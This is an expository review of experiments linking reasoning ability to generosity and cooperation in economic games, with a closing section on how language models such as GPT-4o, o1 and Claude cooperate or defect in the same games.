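Some apparent differences in generosity may be differences in understanding. The confusion that raises contributions in public-goods games is less likely in a dictator game, but a dictator who moves a slider carelessly could still give money by accident. Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara's experiment allows a rough check because in some decisions only the dictator's own payment could change. In those decisions, impulsive dictators left 2.3% of the available money unclaimed, compared with 0.6% for reflective dictators, even though leaving it benefited no one.

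If carelessness caused all of that 1.7-percentage-point gap, similar mistakes could account for almost half of the 3.6-point gap in costly giving. But some dictators may have left money unclaimed on purpose to avoid being too far ahead. Carelessness is also a poor explanation for the gap of about ten points in free gifts, because the two groups did equally well when both payments rose together.

Wealth is another possible explanation. Chen and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Russell James in which charitable giving rose with cognitive ability. People with greater ability often earn more, so the same donation may be a smaller sacrifice for them. Experiments give everyone the same sum to divide, but $10 is worth less to a student with wealthy parents. Few of these studies measure income well enough to control for it.

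Most of the evidence also comes from students at selective universities, whose test scores cover a narrower range than those of the general population. A survey by Armin Falk and colleagues, published in 2018, covered about 80,000 people in 76 countries. People who rated their own maths skills more highly tended to report more altruism and more trust in others. The survey measured altruism by asking about willingness to give to good causes and about a hypothetical donation, so generous answers cost nothing. Laboratory studies also linked greater ability to more generosity when giving was free.

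### Whether cooperation comes more easily than selfishness

According to *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), people who give in the dictator game typically also cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but many cooperators give nothing as dictators. One reason may be that cooperation increases the players' total payoff, whereas giving in the dictator game only transfers money.

In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they think. Cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, because they meet again and can reward or punish one another, so they develop a habit of cooperating and bring it into the laboratory. They notice only on reflection that a stranger in a one-shot game can do nothing to them later. The theory, known as the social heuristics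 hypothesis, implies that thinking should never make people more cooperative in such a game. Researchers have since drawn a parallel with language models that reason before answering.

Across ten studies, people who decided quickly cooperated more. In 2014, Ulrik Nielsen, Jean-Robert Tyran and Erik Wengström likewise found that free-riders in a large online public-goods game took longer to decide than conditional cooperators. Their results did not suggest that free-riders were confused or less able.

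Decision times are a weak guide to intuition, because people also answer quickly when they are careless. María Recalde, Arno Riedl and Lise Vesterlund showed this using public-goods games in which the most profitable contribution was above zero. Quick deciders contributed more than slow ones when the most profitable contribution was low, and less when it was high. People whose hasty choices are spread across the whole range of possible contributions will look generous in the first game and selfish in the second, whatever their motives.

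Rand and colleagues tested whether thinking changes cooperation by randomly assigning people either to decide within ten seconds or to wait at least ten seconds before deciding. Participants played a four-player public-goods game in which each player had $4 and got back 50 cents for every dollar the group contributed. Among those who obeyed the time limits in the laboratory version, the hurried group contributed about 15 percentage points more of their money.

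But about half of the hurried participants missed the deadline, and the researchers excluded them. That exclusion can create a difference between the groups even if hurrying people has no effect. Suppose half of all participants naturally decide quickly and contribute 70%, while the rest decide slowly and contribute 50%. Random assignment gives both groups an average of 60%. Excluding everyone who misses the deadline leaves only quick deciders in the hurried group, which raises its average to 70%. Almost anyone can wait ten seconds, so the group told to wait stays at 60%, and the groups differ by ten points even though the deadline changed nobody's contribution.

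Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the laboratory experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 participants. They fixed their methods in advance, and Rand advised on the design. The table compares the results with those of the original study. A positive number means the hurried group contributed more.

| Participants included | Original study | Replication |
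|---|---|---|
| Only those who obeyed the time limits | 15.3 points | 10.4 points |
| Everyone | 8.6 points | −0.4 points |

In the replication, 65.9% of hurried participants missed the deadline, while 7.5% of those told to wait answered too early. Bouwmeester and colleagues conclude that selection could explain the ten-point difference, much as in the example above, and that the experiment gives no evidence of a causal effect.

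Including everyone also has a drawback, because if two-thirds of people ignore an instruction, the comparison will understate the effect of following it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*, Rand accepted that the result raised important questions but argued from further analyses that at least part of the difference was real. Yet if the deadline had raised contributions by ten points among the third who met it and had no effect on the rest, the full comparison should still have shown a difference of about 3.5 points. The observed difference was close to zero and in the opposite direction.

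Besides setting time limits, experimenters reduce deliberation by having participants remember a string of digits while they decide, tiring them with a demanding task first, or asking them to trust their intuition. In 2016, Rand combined 51 such studies, totaling 15,850 participants, and found that intuition raised cooperation by about six percentage points in games where defecting always pays more.

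A later meta-analysis covered 44 of those experiments and 36 new ones, and included participants even if they had not followed instructions. The average effect fell to 2.2 points. A little over half of it came from six experiments in which participants were told to rely on emotion instead of reason, which raised cooperation by about 15 points. Without those six, the effect was about one point and not statistically significant. It was also about one point in preregistered experiments. A single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to detect an effect that small reliably.

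The emotional instructions may do more than reduce deliberation. Telling people to follow their feelings could bring sympathy to mind or suggest that the experimenter hopes for generosity. If the instructions worked mainly by reducing deliberation, setting a deadline or having people memorize a string of digits should have worked too.

Deliberation makes no clear difference to dictator giving either. *Altruism, fast and slow?* combined 60 experiments that encouraged intuition over deliberation. The average effect on giving was almost exactly zero. People encouraged to rely on intuition gave less in 57% of the experiments and more in the other 43%, but the difference was not statistically significant in 78% of all 60.

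An average of zero could hide opposite effects in different people. *Cognitive reflection, 2D:4D and social value orientation*, a paper mainly about finger length and generosity, cites studies in which intuition increased generosity only among women, or only among people who had played economic games before. But Bouwmeester and colleagues cite evidence that experience weakens the effect. The proposed explanation is that experienced players have learned not to trust their first response. With so many possible subgroups, some contradictory results are likely by chance.

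The link between reflection and cooperation is also unsettled. Johannes Lohse combined the reflection test with time pressure in a one-shot public-goods game and reported in 2016 that more reflective people contributed more, at least when they had time to think. If reflection exposed the advantage of free-riding, they would be expected to contribute less. Hurrying people made no overall difference to contributions.

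The experiments count against the idea that ordinary people are generous until they think it over, since a change of one percentage point would be too small to explain why some people contribute everything and others nothing. They do not rule out an effect of longer thought, because ten seconds is enough to reconsider a first impulse but hardly enough to work through an unfamiliar game.

### Reading other people and exploiting them

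Among adults from the general population in Italy, those who reasoned more strategically were kinder to others on average (Pancotto and Righi, 2021, *Reflectivity relates differently to pro sociality in naïve and strategic subjects*), even though skill at predicting others might be more useful for exploitation than skill at solving puzzles. More reflective people were less kind among those who reasoned strategically, but not among those who didn't. Pancotto and Righi suggest that empathy may help people both to anticipate others' choices and to care about them. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) examines the related question of whether the role of intuition depends on how readily people see things from another person's point of view.

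The trust game separates prediction from kindness better than most games. The sender must guess what the receiver will do, while the receiver already knows what the sender has done. In *To Trust, or Not to Trust* (2015), two studies found that more reflective people trusted more as senders but were not significantly more trustworthy as receivers. The result held regardless of participants' attitudes to risk and to how money should be divided. Since senders in trust games roughly break even on average, reflective senders may have realised that trusting is less costly than it looks.

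Anna Gunnthorsdottir, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith found the reverse pattern in a 2002 study of Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative attitude to other people. Participants rated how far they agreed with statements on topics such as the usefulness of flattery and deceit, then played an anonymous one-shot trust game. Their scores did not predict whether they trusted others, but high scorers were much less likely to repay trust, which is exploitation in the sense used here.

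The Machiavellianism questionnaire measures attitudes, not ability, so its results don't show that people who understand others well take advantage of them. When Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined the available studies in 2013, they found almost no relationship between Machiavellianism and general intelligence. In 2007, Tünde Paal and Tamás Bereczkei reported that Machiavellian people were no better than others at working out what characters in stories were thinking. The people who were good at it tended to be more cooperative.

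Some Machiavellian people nevertheless adjust their behaviour shrewdly. In a small brain-imaging study in 2007, Manfred Spitzer, Urs Fischbacher and colleagues had participants divide money with a partner who could punish them in only some rounds. Participants who were more Machiavellian increased their offers most when punishment was possible and earned more over the whole experiment, much as game theory predicts for a selfish expert.

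## Intelligence and cooperation in repeated games

In one-shot games, people who reason well are not consistently kinder or more selfish than others, but repetition gives even selfish players a reason to cooperate. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, groups with higher scores on reasoning tests usually cooperate more. But players cooperate less when they are told that their partner scored lower than they did.

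### Sorting students by a reasoning test

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, sorted students at the University of Warwick by ability without telling them. On the first day, the students had 30 seconds for each of 30 questions from Raven's matrices. The researchers paid £1 for each correct answer to three randomly chosen questions. Two days later, students who had scored above the median played in one session and the rest in another. When later asked how they thought the groups had been formed, only one or two of about 100 participants mentioned intelligence.

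The groups played the prisoner's dilemma described in the section on theory. Each player earns 48 if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator earns 12. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.75, so games lasted four rounds on average. Players then started again with a new anonymous partner.

The 130 students cooperated at similar rates at the start in the higher- and lower-scoring groups. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring groups and ended at about 40% in the lower-scoring ones. Students in both types of group were about equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel good. Differences in what they learned during the session therefore seem to explain the gap better than differences in kindness.

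Proto and colleagues estimated how many students followed each of several simple strategies. The table shows the results for the last five games and includes another 110 students who played with a continuation probability of 0.5. Conditional cooperation here means tit-for-tat, the grim trigger or a similar strategy. The earnings are what each strategy would have earned on average against the rest of the group.

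| | Higher-scoring groups, δ = 0.75 | Lower-scoring groups, δ = 0.75 | Higher-scoring groups, δ = 0.5 | Lower-scoring groups, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who always defected | 4% | 44% | 60% | 77% |
| Points per round from always defecting | 32.7 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Points per round from conditional cooperation | 46.9 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 25.2 |

In the longer games, students in the lower-scoring groups who always defected hurt their partners and also earned about seven points less per round than they could have by cooperating conditionally. Higher-scoring groups played faster and so had more practice, which explains part of the difference between the groups. But when Proto and colleagues compared groups with equal experience, 21% of students in the higher-scoring groups always defected, versus 43% in the lower-scoring groups.

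In the shorter games, cooperation was low in both kinds of group, although it was still the safer choice by the test in the section on theory. Proto and colleagues conclude that the difference between the groups disappeared, but they first excluded a session in which cooperation had risen, one of the four with higher scorers. The 2014 version of the study gives their conclusion some support. With 60 students in this condition, they reported that cooperation fell in both kinds of group and was, if anything, slightly higher among the lower scorers.

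High scorers did not cooperate in all circumstances. Most of them always defected in the shorter games, where doing so earned about as much as conditional cooperation.

### How small errors add up

Proto and colleagues argue that people with lower intelligence scores make more errors in carrying out their strategies. They compare these errors to goal neglect, in which people fail to follow a rule they know and can state. In a 2008 experiment by John Duncan and colleagues, people saw pairs of letters and numbers and had to read out any letters on one side. An occasional plus or minus sign showed which side to read next. Lower scorers often ignored the sign, even though they could explain what it meant.

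A player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may similarly know that continued cooperation earns more points but still defect to get the extra two. Against a partner who plays grim trigger, the defector later loses an average of 69 points, because a continuation probability of 0.75 gives three more expected rounds, with a loss of 23 points in each.

Players defected only about 2.5% of the time after a round in which both had cooperated, but lower scorers did so more often. Small differences like this can add up over several rounds. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) estimates that players in higher-scoring groups went against their own strategy 2.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% in lower-scoring groups. At these rates, two high scorers who both mean to cooperate would get through a four-round game without an error about 80%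 of the time, compared with about 55% for two low scorers.

Errors can also affect people who were not involved in them. Players in the 2022 study were more likely to begin a game by cooperating if their previous partners had done so. Someone whose partner defects by mistake may therefore be less willing to cooperate with the next partner.

If lower scorers mainly struggle to resist a short-term gain, they should do as well as others in a game without one. Proto and colleagues tested this with the stag hunt. Each player earns 48 if both choose "stag". A player who chooses stag alone earns nothing, while one who chooses "hare" earns 25 whatever the other does. A player whose partner chooses stag therefore has no reason to choose hare. Both kinds of group quickly settled on stag, earning 48 each.

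The difference reappeared in a game where players could take a little more for themselves. Two players who compromised earned 48 each. If only one compromised, that player earned 12 and the other earned 52. If neither did, each earned 10. Higher-scoring groups compromised more often, while lower-scoring groups more often had the unequal split. Together, these results suggest that lower scorers can trust and coordinate well but have trouble giving up a small immediate gain for a larger one later.

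Defecting after mutual cooperation may not always be an error. A player who cares about being ahead may prefer getting 50 points while their partner gets 12 to both getting 48. The experiments in the previous section suggest that less reflective people care more about their relative position. In the stag hunt, a player could also get ahead by deserting a cooperative partner, and hardly anyone did. But a player would have lost 23 points by doing so, so this doesn't rule out a weaker desire to be ahead.

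### Taking turns

Higher scorers were also better at sharing fairly when sharing required planning. In the battle of the sexes game, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. One outcome pays the first player 48 and the second 25, the other pays the reverse, and players who fail to coordinate get nothing. They can earn similar amounts over time by alternating between the outcomes, but they have to work this out without talking.

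Proto and colleagues found that higher- and lower-scoring groups coordinated about equally often, but higher-scoring groups alternated more often, by over ten percentage points. Lower-scoring groups more often repeated the same outcome, which gave the same player the lower payoff of 25 again. The average payoff was about the same in both groups, so alternating mainly made the division more equal.

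Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo found a similar pattern among children playing with others their own age. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) report in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that the children's ability to reach an efficient and equal outcome increased steadily with age. Older children also differ from younger ones in ways other than reasoning, such as how much practice they have had at taking turns.

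### Agreeableness and conscientiousness

Proto and colleagues also sorted other students by personality. Groups high in agreeableness, which includes trust and altruism, cooperated about ten percentage points more in the first round than groups low in it. The difference became small over the session because less agreeable groups also learned to cooperate.

Conscientious groups cooperated less than others from the first round. The researchers attribute this to caution, one of the traits that make up conscientiousness, because a player who cooperates risks getting only 12 points. The effect was particularly strong in one session, and conscientiousness made no significant difference in groups that had not been sorted by it. Proto and colleagues describe the effects of both personality traits as transitory, while the gap between the ability groups started near zero and grew.

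### Mixed groups

Separating people by ability prevents high scorers from taking advantage of low scorers. Proto and colleagues therefore compared separated groups with mixed ones in their 2022 study of 214 students at Heidelberg University. Players again had a 0.75 chance of another round, changed partners after every game and did not know how the researchers had formed the groups.

Average cooperation and earnings were higher in the mixed groups than in the separated ones. Over the first 20 games, the lower-scoring groups cooperated about 22 percentage points less than the mixed groups and earned 5.6 points less per round, while the higher-scoring groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more and earned 2.5 points more. Mixing therefore helped low scorers more than it hurt high scorers, and raised average earnings by about 1.5 points per round. In later games, the difference between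 the higher-scoring and mixed groups was no longer statistically significant, but the lower-scoring groups remained behind.

High scorers earned less in mixed groups, where they had weaker partners, although we would expect them to earn more there if they had been exploiting low scorers. In the mixed groups of the earlier Warwick study, the earnings of high and low scorers converged by the end.

This is good evidence against the idea that clever players will exploit others whenever they can, but players in this game had little to gain from exploitation. A player who defects against a cooperator earns only 2 points more than by cooperating, while the cooperator loses 36. High scorers might behave differently if defecting earned them many more points.

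Low scorers in the mixed groups learned to cooperate more quickly and made fewer errors. The table shows how often "always defect" was the strategy that best fitted a student's choices, or tied for best. It also shows two kinds of error: choosing the wrong action, and losing track of what the strategy requires after seeing what the partner did.

| | High scorers, separated | High scorers, mixed | Low scorers, mixed | Low scorers, separated |
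|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defecting fitted best | 6% | 8% | 13% | 29% |
| Chose the wrong action | 2.8% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Lost track of the strategy | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.7% |

After a partner defected against them, high scorers were less likely to cooperate in the next round in mixed groups than among other high scorers. Proto and colleagues suggest that this harsher response may have led low scorers to pay more attention. The experiment did not vary how harshly high scorers responded, so low scorers may also have learned simply by meeting more partners who cooperated reliably.

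A mathematical model in the same study explains why errors might make players harsher. If nobody makes errors, tit-for-tat and the grim trigger earn the same against each other, because neither player has to retaliate. With errors, two grim-trigger players may get stuck defecting after a single slip, while tit-for-tat players can recover more easily. This gives tit-for-tat an advantage when errors are rare, but as errors become more common, the advantage shrinks and a population is more likely to end up using the grim trigger or always defecting.

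People respond differently to errors that their partner cannot help. In a 2012 experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, the computer sometimes carried out the opposite of what a player had chosen, and players who knew this became more forgiving. Proto and colleagues suggest that punishment seems pointless when it can't make a partner more careful.

### Telling players who scored higher

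The students in the mixed groups did not know whether their partner was more or less able than they were. Lambrecht and colleagues tested the effect of giving players this information. In their main experiment, 100 students in Heidelberg or Frankfurt took the Raven test and then played the same repeated prisoner's dilemma. In some sessions, the screen showed each player's own score, their partner's approximate score and the range of scores in the room. In others, that part of the screen was blank.

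When the scores were on the screen, players with a higher score than their partner were about 12.5 percentage points less likely to begin a game by cooperating. The effect grew with the difference between the two scores. Lower-scoring partners may have opened with cooperation slightly less often, but estimates of their strategies over whole games suggest that they became more cooperative.

Showing the scores reduced lower-scoring players' earnings by about 2.3 points in the opening round, because their higher-scoring partners defected against them more often. The higher-scoring players did not earn significantly more, so their behaviour was not successful exploitation.

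Lambrecht and colleagues think high scorers trusted their partners less because they doubted that the partners would understand the game or play it consistently. If so, the high scorers were probably too pessimistic. According to the calculation in the theory section, cooperating in these games has a higher expected payoff than defecting even if the partner is only 16% likely to be an unforgiving cooperator and otherwise always defects. A better strategist with more accurate beliefs about low scorers would probably have kept cooperating.

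Another possibility is that the scores made the game feel like a contest. In two early sessions of the Warwick study, Proto and colleagues told participants their own scores and the average in the room, and cooperation did not seem to change. Those participants were all in groups of similar ability, so comparison with a weaker partner may matter more than just seeing scores. But two sessions are too few to settle this.

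Higher-scoring players also tried to get their own way in the battle of the sexes. Lambrecht and colleagues had 170 students play the version with payoffs of 48 and 25. When the scores were on the screen, players who had scored higher than their partner were about six percentage points more likely to insist on the outcome they preferred. The increase was about nine points when the researchers compared the same person's choices with lower-scoring and higher-scoring partners.

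Insisting led pairs to settle on the lower-scoring player's preferred outcome less often, but not on the higher-scoring player's any more often. Instead, they more often failed to coordinate and earned nothing.

A further 160 students played a version in which the less favoured player earned 12 points instead of 25. In a 2021 version of the study, Lambrecht and colleagues reported that showing the scores did not significantly affect how often these players coordinated, and that pairs more often settled on the outcome that favoured the lower-scoring player. In the published version, they describe the higher-scoring players as conceding. These players may have expected a partner to accept 25 points but not 12. If so, their willingness to share depended on how much resistance they expected, as a selfish strategist's would.

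These experiments are the clearest evidence that differences in ability can harm cooperation. The harm appeared when players knew about the difference. Mixed groups cooperated well when players were unaware of it.

### Universities, pairs and truck drivers

Less controlled comparisons also link ability with cooperation. In 2008, Garett Jones compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments at different American universities. Cooperation was 5% to 8% higher for every additional 100 points in a university's average SAT score. But Proto and colleagues point out that students at these universities differ in many other ways, any of which might explain the result.

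In *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Omar Al-Ubaydli, Garett Jones and Jaap Weel found that pairs of players with higher average scores on Raven's matrices cooperated more. Studying pairs makes sense because one able player cannot sustain cooperation alone. In the Warwick study, students in a lower-scoring group earned about three points less per round than equally able students in a mixed group.

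Stephen Burks and colleagues studied trainee truck drivers in the United States, who are more typical of working adults than university students are. They reported in 2009 that trainees with higher intelligence scores were more willing to send money first in a trust game. When these trainees moved second, they returned more than others did to a partner who had sent money, and less to one who had not. Conditional cooperators behave this way, although this game was played only once, so partners could not retaliate later.

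The student samples also cover a wider range of intelligence than one might expect. Proto and colleagues estimate that IQs ranged from 76 to 106 among their low scorers and from 102 to 127 among their high scorers. The average in the general population is 100, so low scorers in these experiments were often of ordinary ability.

The games are less representative of everyday life than the players are. Outside the laboratory, people can talk, choose their partners and find out how someone has treated others, and they can usually get some sense of a partner's ability. Proto and colleagues compare their mixed groups to the results of Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to richer neighbourhoods. But neighbours who meet in person are not anonymous. If they judge one another's ability, rightly or wrongly, they may be as distrustful as the students who saw their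 partners' scores.

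## Language models in cooperation and division games

Researchers can run the same language model, the AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with and without extended reasoning. They have no equally direct way to change how well a person reasons. Two groups found in 2025 that models often cooperated less when they reasoned more. Later experiments suggest that reasoning matters less than which goal researchers give a model and which company trained it.

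### Adding reasoning to a model

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a one-shot public-goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them all or contributes them all. The game doubles the contributions and splits them equally among all four players, so a contributor gets 50 points back and gives the other three 50 each. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When Li and Shirado had it write out 15 reasoning steps before deciding, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, it contributed in 33%. Five or six steps were enough to cause most of the drop. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and then answer again cut cooperation by 58%.

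The prompt explained the rules but gave the player no goal. Li and Shirado summarise the last of GPT-4o's five reasoning steps in one trial as "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The goal of self-interest apparently came from GPT-4o's own reasoning.

Li and Shirado also compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. Reasoning models produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Each model played 100 trials of each game.

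| Model | Share given in dictator game | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated in public-goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | 100% | 99% |
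| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32.1% | 96% | 93% |

Every reasoning model gave less and cooperated less than its non-reasoning counterpart. But even DeepSeek-R1, which gave the least in the dictator game, gave 27.6%, about as much as people do.

Even without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 defected in 97% of prisoner's dilemmas, but it gave away nearly half its points in the dictator game. A player who likes equal shares and expects its partner to defect would behave the same way.

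Only the two Claude rows compare a model with itself. OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o, and the two may differ in more than reasoning. With extended thinking, Claude's cooperation fell by only four to six percentage points, although its gifts in the dictator game fell by about nine. GPT-4o's 63-point fall under chain-of-thought prompting also comes from comparing a model with itself, so the effect must depend heavily on the model or on how researchers get it to reason.

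Reasoning had no consistent effect on how readily models refused low offers in the ultimatum game. The smallest offer that o1 would accept averaged 6.8 points out of 100, compared with 10.0 for GPT-4o. But DeepSeek-R1's minimum was 21.9 points, further from selfish play than the 10.0 of DeepSeek-V3, which reasoned less.

Li and Shirado then formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1 and had them play the public-goods game for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These figures appear to be the group's combined gain over what its members would have had if they had all kept all their points. The maximum gain is 4,000, if everyone always contributes.

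In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, which is exploitation in the sense used here. The models also influenced each other over time, but GPT-4o's contributions fell by more than o1's rose. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%. Groups with more copies of o1 earned less.

Among students in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, by contrast, groups with higher reasoning scores cooperated more. One difference is that the students knew the chance of another round, while Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain. Their study's title refers to the theory that people's first impulse is to be generous and that thinking makes them less so. Later experiments with time limits did little to support that theory.

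### Punishment and long memories

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose to join a group with sanctions or one without, then contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one token to give another member one token or take away three.

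Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 that people contributed in the 2006 experiment on which the game is based. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. Because these models come from different companies, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini provides a better test because users can set how much it reasons.

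| o3-mini's reasoning effort | Average contribution | Punishments per reward | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| High | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 |

More reasoning raised contributions but lowered earnings. It also increased the use of punishment, which may explain both. A selfish member who expects punishment has reason to contribute, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model. But each punishment takes four tokens from the group, one from the punisher and three from the target, while a reward only moves a token from one member to another. At high reasoning effort, the copies of o3-mini earned less than the 40 tokens each would have received if nobody had contributed or punished. Their behavior also varied widely, with 66% classified as high contributors and 30% as free-riders.

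Reasoning seems to help when taking too much now leaves a player less to take later. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, tested groups of models that draw on a shared resource. Models with reasoning-oriented training, such as DeepSeek-R1, did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that explicit reasoning often did harm in long repeated games, even though foresight should help there too. Seven open-weight models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game. The prompts told the models to aim for long-term rewards, and each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, up to a limit of 500 rounds. With such a high chance of continuing, even selfish players have ample reason to cooperate.

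When Liu and colleagues let language models see more past rounds, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two earlier rounds, and 21% when it could see 80. Old defections stayed in view and appeared to provoke new ones. When the researchers replaced the real record with an invented one full of cooperation, the models cooperated much more.

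In the trust game, for example, Google's Gemma-3-12B cooperated less as its record of past rounds grew longer, and its average reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. A selfish expert would have earned more by forgiving an occasional defection. Cooperation often declined less when the models answered without writing out their reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning was poor by the models' own stated goal.

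### Equal skill and different rates of cooperation

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. The models had similar scores for strategic depth, which Affonso measured with games such as the guessing game and the centipede game. But they differed widely in ten cooperation games, mostly versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time.

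A model's cooperation rate was more closely related to its developer than to its size, generation or reasoning ability. Anthropic's four most capable models all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. Two direct comparisons suggest that extended reasoning made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with extended reasoning and 39.8% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with it and 28.5% without it.

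Cooperation also changed in opposite directions across successive OpenAI and Google models. At OpenAI, it fell from 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, and from 15.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. At Google, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's decline may be limited to its small models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

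The rates depend partly on the models' opponents. Sixteen models, most of them smaller, played one another as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. Comparisons between the two sets, including between the most and least cooperative models, therefore reflect differences in opponents as well as in the models.

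Looking at how models responded to a partner's last move largely avoids this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% and 1.0% of the time, respectively. Different opponents can't explain the roughly 90-percentage-point gap in how often the two models cooperated after a partner had cooperated.

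Cooperative models did not necessarily ask for less when dividing money. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the sum, compared with an average of 40% for people, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. In the Nash demand game, two players each claim a share of a sum and get nothing if their claims total more than the sum. When models played one another, average claims ranged only from 32% to 51%, whatever the model's rate of cooperation. Affonso concludes that cooperation and bargaining demands are separate traits, but this is tentative because Anthropic's cooperative models also claimed less on average than OpenAI's newest ones. The games had fixed moves and did not test negotiation in words.

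### Cooperation in the last round

A player who cooperates in the known last round of a prisoner's dilemma must value cooperation or the partner's earnings, follow a habit, or misunderstand the game. People usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round, according to Affonso. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and stayed above 54% until round nine, but never cooperated in round ten.

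Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour resembles that of the selfish expert in Kreps and colleagues' model, who cooperates only while a reputation for cooperating is useful. This behaviour also scores highest against tit-for-tat, one of the fixed strategies in the experiment. A model that plays this way will look as cooperative as a more committed partner until the final move.

Affonso suggests that the most capable Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may fail to apply backward induction. They may also be copying their partner's last move. Claude Opus 4.6 would cooperate 57% of the time in round ten if about 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine and it responded to them as it did on average.

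de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, provide evidence against simple misunderstanding. They compared Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o with three newer reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. The models played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Some partners were generous, rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection. Others cooperated just enough to encourage cooperation that they could exploit.

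The newer models cooperated 52% to 57% of the time overall, compared with 57% for Claude 3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. They cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. In the last round against a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but not always if the reputation was bad.

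To test whether the models understood the game, de Melo and colleagues changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned a player more. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 could both identify the more profitable action in that game, so their opposite choices in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma probably reflect different goals or habits.

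The newer models' better understanding may not come from reasoning during the game. They outperformed the older models on this check even with less thinking allowed. The two generations also differ in training data, size and safety training.

### Recent models with a selfish goal

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play a prisoner's dilemma, a traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public-goods game, and told every model to maximise its own total points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o.

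When the models played each game once, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not they were reasoning models. Defecting was the right answer in the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game given their instructions, so we can infer little from it about how they would treat others without those instructions. GPT-4o cooperated about 20% of the time in the public-goods game and about half the time in the others. Some of this cooperation was poor play, because GPT-4o sometimes recognised which action earned more whatever others did, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

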